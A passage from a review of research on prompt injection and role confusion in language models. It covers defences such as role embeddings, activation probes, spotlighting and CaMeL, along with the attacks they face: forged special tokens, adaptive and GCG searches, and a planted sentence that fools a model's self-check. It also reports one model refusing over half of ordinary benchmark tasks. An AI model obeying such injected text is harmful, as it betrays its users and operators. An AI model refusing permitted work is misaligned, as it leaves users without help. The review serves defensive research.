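More training examples can weaken a shortcut once someone has found it, but Wang and colleagues expect the model to learn another. They suspect that the few special tokens that actually separate messages are too weak a signal compared with position or task type, so their fix is to strengthen that signal.

A transformer receives a position number with every token. If the last token of the system message has the number *k*, the first token of the user's message normally has *k* + 1. Wang and colleagues give it the number

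*k* + 1 + *d*

and continue counting from there. If the system message ends at 8 and *d* is 512, the user's message begins at 521. The order within each message stays the same, but every user token is now far from every system token. The model then goes through the same training with the new numbers. The table gives the share of attacks that Llama-3-8B resisted, in per cent:

| Attack collection | No extra training | First training set | First set with gap | First set plus swapped examples |
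|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf, summarisation | 10 | 90 | 85 | 94 |
| Gandalf, ignore instructions | 0 | 86 | 94 | 94 |
| TensorTrust, extracting secrets | 4 | 33 | 62 | 96 |
| TensorTrust, forcing access | 4 | 33 | 37 | 72 |

The gap helped against three of the four collections, but swapped examples did at least as well on all four. This favours the data-based repair that Wang and colleagues consider inadequate. The gap helped more with the second shortcut. Adding it to the swapped examples helped the model cope better with extra sentences at the start of the system message. On Google's Gemma-2-9B, the gap alone raised resistance to the extraction attacks from 70% to 92%.

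The repair lowered Llama's accuracy on ordinary password entries only slightly, from 98% without the gap to 96% or 97% with it. An attacker can't imitate the gap by typing, because the software assigns the position numbers.

But the experiment had only one system message and one user message. With two roles, a gap that marks a change of speaker also identifies the new speaker. In an agent's conversation, the next speaker could be the user, the assistant or a tool, and a gap of fixed size doesn't indicate which. Wang and colleagues also didn't test the method on fake special tokens, as Edelman and colleagues note.

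### Why training against one forgery leaves another

Using an artificial language, Edelman and colleagues showed that a model can learn a wrong rule even when every training example has the right answer. After training against misleading words, their tiny transformers trusted any role name that seemed to begin a message.

The model learned that trust in the first stage of training. One in ten of the early documents labelled its speakers with ordinary tokens, much as typed dialogues on real web pages do. Those labels were accurate, so it made sense for the model to learn them. No message in the later stages contained a fake marker, so nothing taught the model to stop relying on typed labels.

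Edelman and colleagues worked out how three possible rules perform on four kinds of conversation:

| Rule for finding the speaker | Ordinary conversation | Misleading words | Fake markers | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge by the words | Correct | Fooled | Correct | Fooled |
| Trust any marker, real or fake | Correct | Correct | Fooled | Fooled |
| Trust only real markers | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |

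Training can teach a model to follow one rule rather than another only if some examples have different answers under the two rules. In ordinary conversations, all three rules give the same answers. Examples with misleading words rule out the first rule, but the other two still agree on them, and the tiny transformers learned the wrong one. This was the average result over 64 training runs, and models with three layers behaved much like those with two.

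The Qwen3.5-27B experiment tested whether the same thing happens in a full-sized model. The researchers trained one copy on questions about three forgeries made of misleading content and another on questions about four that used fake markers. They then tested both copies on forgeries, conversations and question wordings that were not in either copy's training data. Each copy learned to resist the type of forgery it was trained on but became little or no better at resisting the other.

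Models may therefore get better at resisting familiar injections without getting better at recognising roles. This could explain why recent commercial models resist many ordinary attacks but still obey a forged user message almost as readily as a real one. This is still a hypothesis, because nobody outside the companies that train these models knows which forgeries the training data contains.

### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

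A fixed test measures how well a model resists attacks written in advance, but a real attacker can see what fails and try something else. Ye and colleagues cite *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper by Nasr and colleagues, as evidence that this makes a large difference. According to Ye and colleagues, human testers and adaptive attacks often approached a 100% success rate on models with nearly perfect scores on injection benchmarks.

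Guo and colleagues tested their own model this way. They hired 127 people in the United States to try to make the model break rules from the training tasks, such as keeping a PIN secret, and let them revise their attacks as often as they liked. Those who succeeded shared a bounty, usually $510 for each combination of model and task type. The monitor in the last row is a second copy of the model that checks each response for violations.

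| Model | Average attempts per task | Tasks with a successful attack | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 33 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5-Mini-R | 52 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-Mini-R with monitor | 43 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

The training clearly helped, because testers tried harder and succeeded less. But the model with a perfect score on OpenAI's fixed injection test still failed in 11.7% of these tasks. That seems to be the rate for individual testers. Most combinations went to 17 testers, so the share that at least one of them broke was probably higher. The two tests aren't directly comparable, since these testers attacked simple rules in a chat, while OpenAI's test involved an agent reading poisoned tool output.

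The researchers also trained an attacker. They rewarded a version of GPT-5 without safety training for making GPT-5-Mini-R break its rules, and kept GPT-5-Mini-R fixed while the attacker learned. The attacker rarely succeeded at first, but its success rate gradually climbed. The monitor slowed this progress but didn't stop it.

Fixed tests can also make a defence look less useful than it is. On those tests, safeguards such as a monitor gave GPT-5-Mini-R little or no extra protection and made its ordinary answers worse. Only the adaptive tests showed that the monitor stopped some attacks the model missed.

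### Could wider training data close the gap?

Edelman and colleagues concede that future models may become completely resistant to the forgeries in their paper by training on examples of them. Their results give some reason for optimism, because the copy of Qwen trained on four kinds of fake marker recognised all seven other kinds in the test. A developer therefore wouldn't have to collect every possible spelling. Wallace and colleagues' training also made their model more resistant to attacks that the training had left out.

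An obvious next step is to train one model on misleading words, fake markers and combinations of both. According to the table of rules, that data would rule out both wrong rules. Edelman and colleagues trained their two copies of Qwen separately, so their results don't show how a model with both kinds of training would behave.

They doubt that even this would be enough, because the model could learn another wrong rule that fits the larger collection. For example, it might learn to distrust any message containing something that resembles a special token. That rule would stop the forgeries in the training data but not a plausible request without markers, and it could cause trouble for a programmer who asks for help with a chat template. SecAlign shows how easily a model can learn a wrong rule, since its training examples were all correct and still taught the model to ignore the user.

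Guo and colleagues suggest training the attacker and the defender together, so that the attacker keeps looking for whatever rule the defender has learned. This would avoid a fixed list of forgeries, but the attacker would still explore only the attacks that its tasks reward. The tasks in *IH-Challenge* reward it for making the model break a rule. To train for role perception, developers could instead reward the attacker for making the model attribute a passage to the wrong role. The software can check this because it knows the true role.

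## Can true roles be built into the model, or role confusion be detected inside it?

Training changes how a model responds to its input, but not the input itself. The chat template still marks the role only at the start of each message. Some researchers have redesigned the model so that every token carries its role. Others leave the model unchanged and search its activations for signs that it is processing text from one role as if it came from another. Both approaches depend on the harness, which already has the role of each message.

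### A second vector for every token

A transformer starts by looking up each token in a table of vectors (lists of numbers). The word "lemon" gets the same vector in a system message as on a web page, so the model has to work out the role from other tokens. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Instructional Segment Embedding* that this is weak because the few tokens that carry information about rank may lose influence over a long document, and because an attacker can copy them.

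Their design adds a second, much smaller table with one vector each for system text, user text, data and the model's own output. If the token at position *m* has the number *x_m* and the role *h_m*, the model receives

*e_m* = *E*_token[*x_m*] + *E*_role[*h_m*]

The software adds the role vector *h_m* to the words on a page, so an attacker who chooses every word still can't choose the vector. An attacker can't choose the position gap from the previous section either, but that gap only marks a change of speaker, while a role vector also identifies the new speaker. Edelman and colleagues note that Panickssery and Ackerman proposed role embeddings too, in a January 2025 post on the AI Alignment Forum.

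The new table has only 16,384 numbers for a model whose vectors have 4,096, but the rest of the model has to learn to use it. Wu and colleagues started with Llama models of 8 and 13 billion parameters that nobody had trained as assistants, and adjusted all the parameters on examples of instructions and good answers.

In one set of tests, the data contained text meant to make the model print the word "hacked". The table shows the percentage of these attacks that Llama-2-13B resisted. Both versions had special tokens around the instructions and the data.

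| Training examples | Place of the injection | Special tokens only | With role vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks | End of the data | 50.6 | 66.4 |
| Ordinary tasks | Both ends | 50.7 | 61.1 |
| Ordinary tasks and attacks | End of the data | 99.2 | 99.8 |
| Ordinary tasks and attacks | Both ends | 82.9 | 90.3 |

Role vectors helped most against attacks that used an invented exchange. After training on ordinary tasks, the model resisted 7.2% of these attacks without role vectors and 40.4% with them. The quality of its ordinary answers hardly changed.

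An attacker who adapts the injection still has a good chance of succeeding. In tests on Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o repeatedly rewrote the injection to make it more effective. The most resistant version of the model, which had both role vectors and training on attacks, stopped 69.7% of these injections, compared with 65.4% for the same training without role vectors.

Another result makes it doubtful that the model identifies the role directly from the vectors. When the researchers replaced the special tokens with plain-text headings, role vectors made almost no difference after ordinary training. Across 17 attacks, the model's resistance rate was 24.8% without them and 24.5% with them. If the model could identify the speaker directly from the vectors, they should have worked without special tokens too. Wu and colleagues recommend using role vectors and special tokens together.

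The vectors do affect behaviour, though. When the researchers gave the data the user's vector instead of its own, one model's resistance to a plain injection fell from 87.0% to 76.9%. A harness that attaches the wrong role would therefore weaken this defence.

### Turning the data through 90 degrees

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, mark data without adding any parameters. Instructions keep their usual vectors. For data, the software takes the numbers in each vector two at a time and rotates each pair through 90 degrees:

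(*a*, *b*) becomes (−*b*, *a*)

The rotated vector has the same length as the original and is perpendicular to it, since *a* × (−*b*) + *b* × *a* = 0. Each token therefore has two clearly different vectors, one for instructions and one for data.

The researchers built this rotation into six base models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, then trained them on about 51,800 ordinary tasks. None of the tasks contained an attack, so any improvement had to come from the design rather than from memorised attacks. The standard comparison models had the same training, with special tokens around each part and a prompt explaining which part was which.

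To measure separation, the researchers inserted an unrelated instruction either among the real instructions or in the data. The score is the share of instructions that a model ignored in the data, out of those it followed when they were among the real instructions. Rotation raised this score by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points. It had little effect on the quality of ordinary answers, although on Mistral 7B one measure of usefulness fell and another rose slightly.

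Attacks also succeeded less often. The averages for the six models, in per cent, were:

| Collection of indirect injections | Standard model | With rotation |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text tasks | 14.7 | 4.9 |
| BIPIA, coding tasks | 15.3 | 8.8 |
| StruQ, standard attacks | 45.6 | 28.1 |
| StruQ, modified attacks | 45.0 | 36.0 |

The drop in the last row's average comes mostly from two of the six models. The success rate fell from 45.3% to 7.6% on Qwen3 8B and from 24.3% to 10.8% on Mistral 7B. On each of the other four models, between 47% and 51% of attacks succeeded, about as many as before. Against attacks by the user, rotation lowered the average success rate by 8.6 points on the TensorTrust collection and 9.4 points on Gandalf, and made no difference on a third collection, RuLES.

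Zverev and colleagues also tested how well a linear classifier could separate instruction tokens from data tokens inside Llama 3.1 8B. In the rotated model, the classifier was perfect as soon as the tokens entered, and it stayed more accurate in later layers than in the other designs. With Wu and colleagues' role vectors, it was also perfect at first, but in later layers it did only about as well as in a standard model.

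Their final experiment used the usual, unrotated vectors for the tokens of an injected instruction, without changing the text. The model then followed the injection almost twice as often. This shows that the role mark itself affects obedience, which the earlier probe studies could not show because they never changed the role signal alone. However, it doesn't show how roles are represented in an ordinary model, which has no such mark.

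The two papers differ on how much role vectors help. On the same base model, Llama-2-13B, Wu and colleagues found a gain of about 16 points after ordinary training, while Zverev and colleagues found that the success rate of similar attacks fell only from 45.3% to 44.2%. They used different versions of the training data and different settings, so the benefit may depend on details that a developer would have to work out by trial and error.

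### Repeating the role at every layer

If the signal fades, the software can add it again. Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, give each layer its own table of role vectors. If *x_ij* stands for the activations of token *i* at layer *j*, and *k_i* is the token's privilege level, the layer works with

*x′_ij* = *x_ij* + *S_j*[*k_i*]

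where *S_j* is that layer's table. The design has one level for system and user instructions together, one for data and one for the model's replies. On Llama-3.1-8B this adds about 400,000 parameters, or 0.005% of the total.

All the designs in the comparison had the same two rounds of training, the first on about 52,000 ordinary tasks. The second added injections and used either correct answers alone or pairs of good and bad answers, as SecAlign does. After training, handwritten attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time on every design, including the one with only special tokens, so these results don't show which design was best.

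The researchers therefore used GCG, the optimised attack that requires the model's weights. The table gives its success rates in per cent:

| Model | Second round of training | Special tokens | Role vectors at the input | Role vectors at every layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Correct answers | 38 | 48.1 | 4.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Pairs | 29.1 | 46.6 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Correct answers | 88 | 36.6 | 22.6 |
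| Qwen2.5-7B | Pairs | 32 | 7.7 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Correct answers | 77 | 19.9 | 11.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Pairs | 13 | 4 | 2.8 |

Repeating the role gave the lowest attack success rate in all six comparisons. The paper reports rates 1.6 to 9.2 times lower than those of the next-best design, although the last row gives only 1.4. Role vectors added only at the input did worse than special tokens on the smallest model and better on the other two, which adds to the doubt about how reliable they are.

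The attacker tried only to make the model print "hacked!", and the search stopped after 50 steps on models trained with correct answers and after 200 on those trained with pairs. A longer search might have found more successful attacks. Kariyappa and Suh acknowledge that their design offers no guarantee and that they tested only single exchanges, not agent work.

The defence usually reduced ordinary performance only slightly. The main exception was Llama-3.1-8B. When trained on correct answers, it scored 4.2% worse than a model without the defence. Qwen2.5 needed role vectors with starting values five times as large as usual, because its activations are much larger than Llama's and the usual vectors had too little effect on them.

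### A separate stream for each role

The designs described so far keep a single sequence and add a role to its tokens. In *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026), Su, Yang and colleagues split the sequence into parallel streams of tokens, one each for the user, the system, the model's answer and its private reasoning. Tokens can still take in information from other streams through attention, so the model can use what the user wrote when it writes its answer.

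The design is mainly meant to let a model do several things at once. A model with a single sequence can't read new input while it is writing, so today's harnesses break long files into chunks, hand work to subagents or make the user interrupt. The model must be instruction-tuned (trained on examples of instructions and answers) in the new format.

Parallel streams could also help against forgery. If the harness put web pages in their own stream, the forged notice on the lemon tart page could still look like a new message, but all its tokens would stay in the web-page stream. According to Edelman and colleagues, parallel streams increase resistance to prompt injection. But developers would have to rebuild any software that expects one continuous sequence, so this is a bigger change than adding a vector.

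### Would a forger still succeed?

Edelman and colleagues point out that several of these proposals, including both role-embedding methods, the position gap and the parallel streams, were reported to resist injections better but weren't tested against fake special tokens. Wu and colleagues did test forged plain-text headings, such as one announcing a response, but not spelled-out special tokens. The main results for ASIDE give one success rate for each collection of attacks, so they don't show how the rotation handles fake special tokens.

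Some forgeries may still work, because ordinary conversations don't teach a model to prefer real special tokens to other cues and may not teach it to prefer role vectors either. In such conversations, text with the user's vector also reads like a user's text, so a model could learn to go by the style and pay little attention to the vector. Attaching the role to every token makes it easier for the model to learn to rely on the vector, but it still needs training examples that it can't get right by style alone.

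However, giving every token a role could provide the model with information missing from the current format. In the lemon tart example, no marker separates the harness's own words from the attacker's notice. Wu and colleagues suggest using separate vectors for different kinds of outside text, such as web pages and the output of other tools. A harness could then mark its own words differently from the page author's, even within one message. It could also separately mark text that it can detect the user pasted from elsewhere.

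ASIDE, as tested, distinguishes only instructions from data. Kariyappa and Suh's design gives system and user instructions the same level, so its role signal can't reveal that a user is posing as the system. Neither design settles how a model should handle a README file, which arrives as data but may contain instructions the user wants the model to follow.

All the published results for role vectors and rotation come from models with at most 13 billion parameters, and most are from single exchanges. These designs require retraining the model, so a company that builds its app on someone else's model can't add them.

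### Asking the model who spoke

Role confusion can be detected without retraining the model. The harness has a record of each message's true role, so if it can also determine which role the model has assigned to the text, it can treat any mismatch as a warning. Edelman and colleagues tried two ways of determining the assigned role.

In the first method, the user quoted part of an earlier message after the conversation and asked the model, "Did I send this to you?" This exposed every forgery on two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B, until the attacker added a sentence telling the model to attribute everything to a tool.

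With that sentence, the check caught almost none of 1,000 forgeries on Gemma and 25% of them on Qwen. The question goes to the same model the attacker has just fooled, so it's not surprising that the attacker can influence the answer. Asking about every passage would also be slow and expensive.

Known-answer detection, an older method that Kariyappa and Suh describe, has a similar weakness. The software gives the model the suspect text along with a test instruction that has a secret answer. If the model doesn't return the answer, the text has probably diverted it. An attacker can get past this by telling the model to return the answer first and then follow the injected instruction.

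### A probe trained on random tokens

The second attempt reads the model's activations, so the model doesn't have to answer questions. Ye and colleagues built the first role probes by putting the same passages under different role labels. Edelman and colleagues also used a linear probe, but trained it on whole conversations and got the best results when the words were random.

Each training conversation had a realistic sequence of turns, in which a user's turn led to an answer or a tool call, and every tool call led to a tool output. The real special tokens and role names were in the right places, but the content was tokens drawn at random from the model's vocabulary. Tool names and message lengths were also random, with a median message length of 40 tokens.

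The probes learned to predict from the model's activations at every layer whether a token was in a tool message or in a user or assistant message. Each probe trained on 86,650 conversations, none of which contained an attack. Because the wording didn't indicate who was speaking, the probes had to learn how the model represents the role itself.

In use, the harness runs the probe on every token of a tool message and takes the highest score. If *h_t* stands for the activations at token *t*, it raises an alarm when

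max_t P(not tool | *h_t*) > τ

where τ is a threshold that the operator chooses. An average would let an attacker hide a short forgery in a long, harmless page, but extra harmless text can't lower the maximum. In one example that the researchers published, the scores rose on the parts of a forgery that imitated the user and the assistant, and stayed low on the part that imitated a tool.

### Why false alarms matter so much

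Lowering τ catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms. The *true-positive rate* is the share of attacks that raise an alarm, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless messages that do. Attacks are rare, so even a low false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than real ones.

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that an assistant reads 10,000 messages from tools, of which 10 contain attacks. A detector with a true-positive rate of 90% catches 9 of them. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it also flags about 100 of the 9,990 harmless messages. The operator gets about 109 alarms, and only one in twelve is real. The next table shows what happens to the same invented numbers when the false-positive rate falls:

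| False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 9 | 1 | 90% |

Edelman and colleagues compare detectors only at false-positive rates between 0 and 1%, because a detector with a higher rate can look good on many charts and still be almost useless in a busy assistant. If it caught 95% of attacks but flagged one in twenty harmless messages, users would soon learn to dismiss its warnings.

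### How well the probe worked

The researchers tested the probe on the same two open models. The 2,156 harmless runs came from AgentDojo, from the researchers' own testbed and from a public collection of agent conversations. The attacks came from AgentDojo and the testbed, whose attacks ranged from plain imitations of a user's wording to complete forgeries with fake special tokens. They ran every attack eight times and dropped those that never fooled the model, which left 3,909 attacks on Gemma and 6,743 on Qwen.

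On both models, the probe caught more than 99% of the attacks without flagging any harmless message. It also caught all the forgeries that told the model to lie about its sources.

Edelman and colleagues compared the probe with three others:

- **Single passages.** They trained more than a hundred probes on each model in the manner of Ye and colleagues and kept the best one.
- **Imitations of wording.** This probe learned to separate harmless conversations from injections that imitate only a user's wording.
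- **Wording and fake special tokens.** This one also had injections with fake special tokens among its training examples.

The probe trained on random tokens beat all three, although two of them were trained on realistic attacks and it was not. The weaker of those two was trained without fake special tokens, so it had apparently learned what particular attacks look like.

If the runs are independent, zero false alarms in 2,156 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.14%. In the invented example above, that would mean as many as 14 false alarms alongside 9 or 10 real ones. The probe may also do worse on harmless text that resembles a conversation, such as a saved customer-service chat. A model could easily mistake the customer's lines for its own user's, and the probe would then flag them.

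The tests also did not include an attacker who searched for text that fools both the model and the probe. Someone with the weights of an open model could try this with a search like GCG. Zhan and colleagues searched through other spellings of the markers and recovered most of the attack's strength on one model, which suggests that such a search is worth worrying about.

The results also offer evidence on whether models misidentify the speaker or recognise the tool and obey it anyway. All the attacks in the test had fooled the model at least once, and the probe found a mismatch in nearly all of them. For these two models and these forgeries, obedience therefore usually came with role confusion, though this doesn't prove that the confusion caused the obedience.

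### Anthropic's probes for Claude Opus 5

Anthropic also uses linear probes. According to Edelman and colleagues, its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 discusses probes that detect and flag injected instructions. A role probe instead flags text that the model attributes to the wrong speaker, so a probe for injected instructions could in principle catch an injection that doesn't imitate anyone.

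Edelman and colleagues' comparison doesn't include Anthropic's probes, so it can't show which approach is better. The two attack-trained classifiers in that comparison each learned from only 400 injected conversations, so their weaker results are little evidence of what a company with far more data can achieve. A detector also works separately from the model's own resistance. Claude Opus 5 obeyed forged user messages about as often as real ones in AgentDojo, but that doesn't show whether a probe would have flagged the forged ones.

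For commercial models such as Opus 5, this kind of detection depends on the company that runs the model. The probe adds little computation because it only does a simple calculation on activations the model already produces.

### What a role probe misses

A role probe can't detect an injection that doesn't imitate a role. In the ChatGPhish demonstration, a web page contained an instruction for ChatGPT to end its summary with an account notice, but the instruction wasn't presented as coming from the user or the system. A model can correctly treat such text as part of a page and still follow it. The probe then detects no role confusion, because the model's representation of the role matches the true one.

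It is less certain that the probe would catch forged system messages. It was trained to separate tool text from user and assistant text, and the training left out system text. The probe might still flag a notice that the model processes as a system message, because it wouldn't look like tool output either. But the attacks in Edelman and colleagues' tests impersonate the user, so the result of more than 99% may not apply to a notice like the one on the lemon tart page.

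The comparison depends on the harness's record being correct. When OpenClaw put a stranger's words in its "System:" channel, the harness recorded the wrong source. A probe on the model would have found system-like text where the harness had recorded system text, and raised no alarm. It would also miss an attacker's request that compression had moved into a user message. Role vectors and separate streams have this weakness too, because the software would attach the wrong role to every token of the misplaced text.

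## What can the software around the model do?

A developer who builds an app on someone else's model still controls the harness. Some measures in the harness make the model less likely to mistake the lemon tart notice for a message from the operator. Others limit the harm when the model still makes that mistake.

An app needs both kinds, because even the best current models still fail against a persistent attacker. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) tested models against an attacking model that could query its target many times. The most resistant target, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, withstood 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries and 66% when it had the most queries.

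### Before the text reaches the model

The harness could fetch a page only when the user asks for it. This prevents injection through automatic link previews, but the assistant then can't use a link's content until the user asks about it. This restriction wouldn't help in the lemon tart example, where the user asked about the recipe.

The harness could also pass on less of the page. If the app needs only the cooking time, it can extract a number, which can't contain a forged notice. But the model needs some of the author's prose to judge whether a recipe is worth trying. Capping the length of that prose achieves little, because the notice is one sentence long, and the injections in *Silent Egress* worked despite a 500-character limit.

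OpenClaw removes typed special tokens from outside text, covering the formats of six model families. This mainly protects people who run their own models with programs such as vLLM, which can turn a typed marker into a real special token. According to OpenClaw's documentation, OpenAI and Anthropic do their own cleaning of the requests they receive. OpenClaw also advises owners to choose settings that split or escape special tokens, where the program offers them. This is better than removing the tokens, because deleting characters can damage harmless text, such as a file about chat templates that a programmer wants help with. Neither method stops a forger who uses ordinary words, or one who finds another spelling that the model accepts, as Zhan and colleagues did.

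### Why a list of forbidden strings needs constant repair

OpenClaw puts outside text between two boundary markers, each a label for untrusted external content in angle brackets. An attacker could make a web page seem to end early by including the closing marker in its text. OpenClaw therefore searches outside text for copies of its markers and replaces them with a placeholder.

A marker that is only roughly right may still work on a model, so an exact search would miss too much. The code converts full-width letters and 13 pairs of look-alike brackets to their ordinary forms, then ignores capitalization when searching. This still missed markers with spaces instead of underscores between the words. After version 2026.3.8, *fix(security): harden replaceMarkers() to catch space/underscore boundary marker variants*, by urianpaul94 and frankekn, extended the search to spaces, tabs and line breaks,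 and added a fourteenth pair of brackets.

The list can contain only the variants someone has thought of, and nobody knows all the variants a model will accept. The repaired search still finds the words only if a space, a line break or an underscore separates them, so any other separator would need another repair.

### Putting text in the right role

The harness should give the preview the tool role and keep the system role for notices that it writes itself. Sometimes a user's choice has to affect the system prompt. In GitHub's example, an app lets users pick a persona for the assistant, and the safe version accepts only "pirate", "teacher" or "poet". The developer doesn't have to update this list whenever an attacker invents a new spelling, but users can't choose a persona that the developer didn't anticipate.

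In a group chat, an agent may follow instructions from strangers as well as from its owner. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested an OpenClaw agent on a real server with test accounts for email, chat and a cryptocurrency wallet. The researchers tried 169 attacks on each of five models, including GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, and between 10.7% and 29.6% succeeded, depending on the model. Attacks in which an unverified group-chat participant simply addressed the agent worked on every model. The researchers conclude that the agent trusts such participants too much, and note that the software can give their messages a role that carries authority.

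Labelling each message with its correct role takes little effort, but it can't protect a model that infers who is speaking from the style of the text. The forgeries by Edelman and colleagues worked even though they were inside correctly labelled tool output.

### Spotlighting and secret markers

*Spotlighting*, which Hines and colleagues proposed in 2024, marks outside text to help the model tell it apart from instructions. In the simplest version, which *RAISED* (2026) describes, the harness puts every tool result between « and » and adds a sentence to the system prompt forbidding the model to follow instructions between those marks. Two other versions change the text itself. Data-marking inserts a special character between the words, and encoding converts the text into a code the model has to decode.

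An attacker could type » to make the marked text seem to end early. *MetaPI* (2026) avoids this with a random marker that the harness generates for each run, which nobody writing a page beforehand could know. But if the agent quoted the marker in a web request, the attacker could use it in a page that the agent reads later in the same run. A new marker for each tool result would reduce that risk.

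*LTBD* (2026) uses markers whose internal vectors are learned in training, so typing the same characters doesn't reproduce them. Even attackers who knew the markers and the layout succeeded in at most 0.48% of attempts on three small models. But the training data included the same five types of forgery as the test, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method stops new types.

A marker that nobody can forge shows where the outside text begins and ends, but the model can still obey what is inside. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested spotlighting and *prompt sandwiching*, in which the harness repeats the user's request after the outside text. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but when a search program adapted the wording, attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. Human testers also found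 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching.

One injection that defeated sandwiching was disguised as an access rule that listed steps the agent had to complete before doing the user's task. It contained no forged boundary, so a secret marker would not have exposed it.

Spotlighting's results against fixed attacks vary between models. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that it lowered the attack success rate from 37.8% to 27.6% on GPT-4o and from 11.9% to 3.8% on Claude Sonnet 3.5, but raised it from 11.9% to 14.9% on Llama 3.3 70B. In *AgentShield* (2026), three of four models showed no benefit or did worse. Spotlighting barely affected ordinary work in *AgentDyn*, so operators can add it with little downside, but they can't rely on it alone.

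### A reader without tools

The harness can also give the page to a second model that has no tools. OpenClaw recommends such a *reader agent*, which summarises outside text and passes only the summary to the main agent. In the version that *ORBIT* (2026) tested, the reader is told that the content may be hostile and that it should summarise the facts and ignore any instructions in the content.

A reader model fooled by the lemon tart notice can't send an email or open a web address, but it can write in its summary that the operator requires a link in every reply. The main agent then receives the request in the words of a helpful model, much as it would after context compression. The attacker has to get past two models instead of one, but the operator pays for an extra model call and the summary loses some detail.

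A stricter harness would accept only fixed-form answers from the reader agent, such as a cooking time and a yes or no. Messages between agents need limits too. OpenClaw lets any agent message any other by default, so a compromised reader agent could pass instructions to an agent with more powerful tools unless the owner restricts this.

### How CaMeL separates control from data

Willison's *dual-LLM pattern* of 2023 goes further and keeps all outside text, including summaries of it, away from the model that plans the work. Debenedetti and colleagues built on this idea in 2025 with CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. Suppose that the user of the cooking app wants to send the author of the lemon tart recipe a question, using the email address on the page:

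1. A planning model receives the user's request but nothing from the page. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the page, extracts the address and sends the question.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs the address, the interpreter gives the page to a reading model. This model has no tools and can only return a value.
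4. The interpreter stores the value with a label, called a *capability*, that records where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with the developer's policies and allows or blocks the call.

The attacker can't add a step to the plan, because the planning model finished it before any model read the page. But if the attacker puts a false address on the page, the program would still send the question there. CaMeL therefore needs labels as well as two models. A policy could forbid sending email to any address from an untrusted page, but that would also block the user's legitimate request.

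The original lemon tart notice is harder to stop, because the attacker only wants a link in the reply. A plan for judging the recipe would show the user the reading model's opinion, which could contain the attacker's link. The developer would need a separate rule about which links the app may display.

*CaMeLoT* adds a check of the whole plan before any tool runs. A company could require, for example, that no plan disconnects a computer from its network without approval. A program called a model checker searches the possible paths through the plan for a violation, and if it finds one, the planning model can repair the plan. This avoids running the early steps of a plan that a policy would block at the last step. The checker simplifies loops to keep the search finite, so it may reject some safe plans.

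### What the separation costs

CaMeL stops most standard attacks, but the agent completes fewer tasks. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, adapted AgentDojo for teams of agents, in which one agent delegates work to specialists. They ran CaMeL separately in each agent, with no policies on the labels, so the results show the effect of planning before reading. Each attack rate comes from 949 trials:

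| Model | Tasks completed, no CaMeL | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Attack success, no CaMeL | Attack success, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 84.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

The two strongest models lost much less than GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, presumably because they write better plans. The task figures for Fable 5 leave out the 52 of 97 tasks that it refused even without an attack, perhaps because it recognised a security test. The strongest models also had the least to gain, because these fixed attacks rarely or never fooled them. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that an adaptive attacker could still succeed against GPT-5.5.

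Adding policies on the labels further reduces how often the assistant completes the user's task. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With the policies on, it blocked every attack in the completed runs, but it accomplished the user's task in only 18 of 48 attempts (37.5%) on each of two models, about half its rate with the policies off.

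Planning alone stopped most attacks in these tests, because in 97 of the 144 pairs of user task and attack, the attack required a tool that a sensible plan for the user's task would never include. Two such attacks still succeeded with the policies off. The user had asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely, and the planning model wrote a program with a branch for every tool, so whoever wrote the file could choose which tool to use.

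Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's labels. For example, a program might start with a variable set to "rich" and change it only if the bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips the change, and CaMeL never labels the variable as secret, even though its value reveals that the balance is high. CaMeL's retries are another gap, because an attacker can learn a little about a secret from whether a policy blocked each attempt.

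Their own agent, Randori, runs on a small programming language whose label tracking they proved correct with proof-checking software. Its plans can explicitly approve an untrusted value. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL without policies and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to pay whatever a file requested, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Labels can't distinguish the original file from the altered one, because the user asked the agent to trust the file.

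### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

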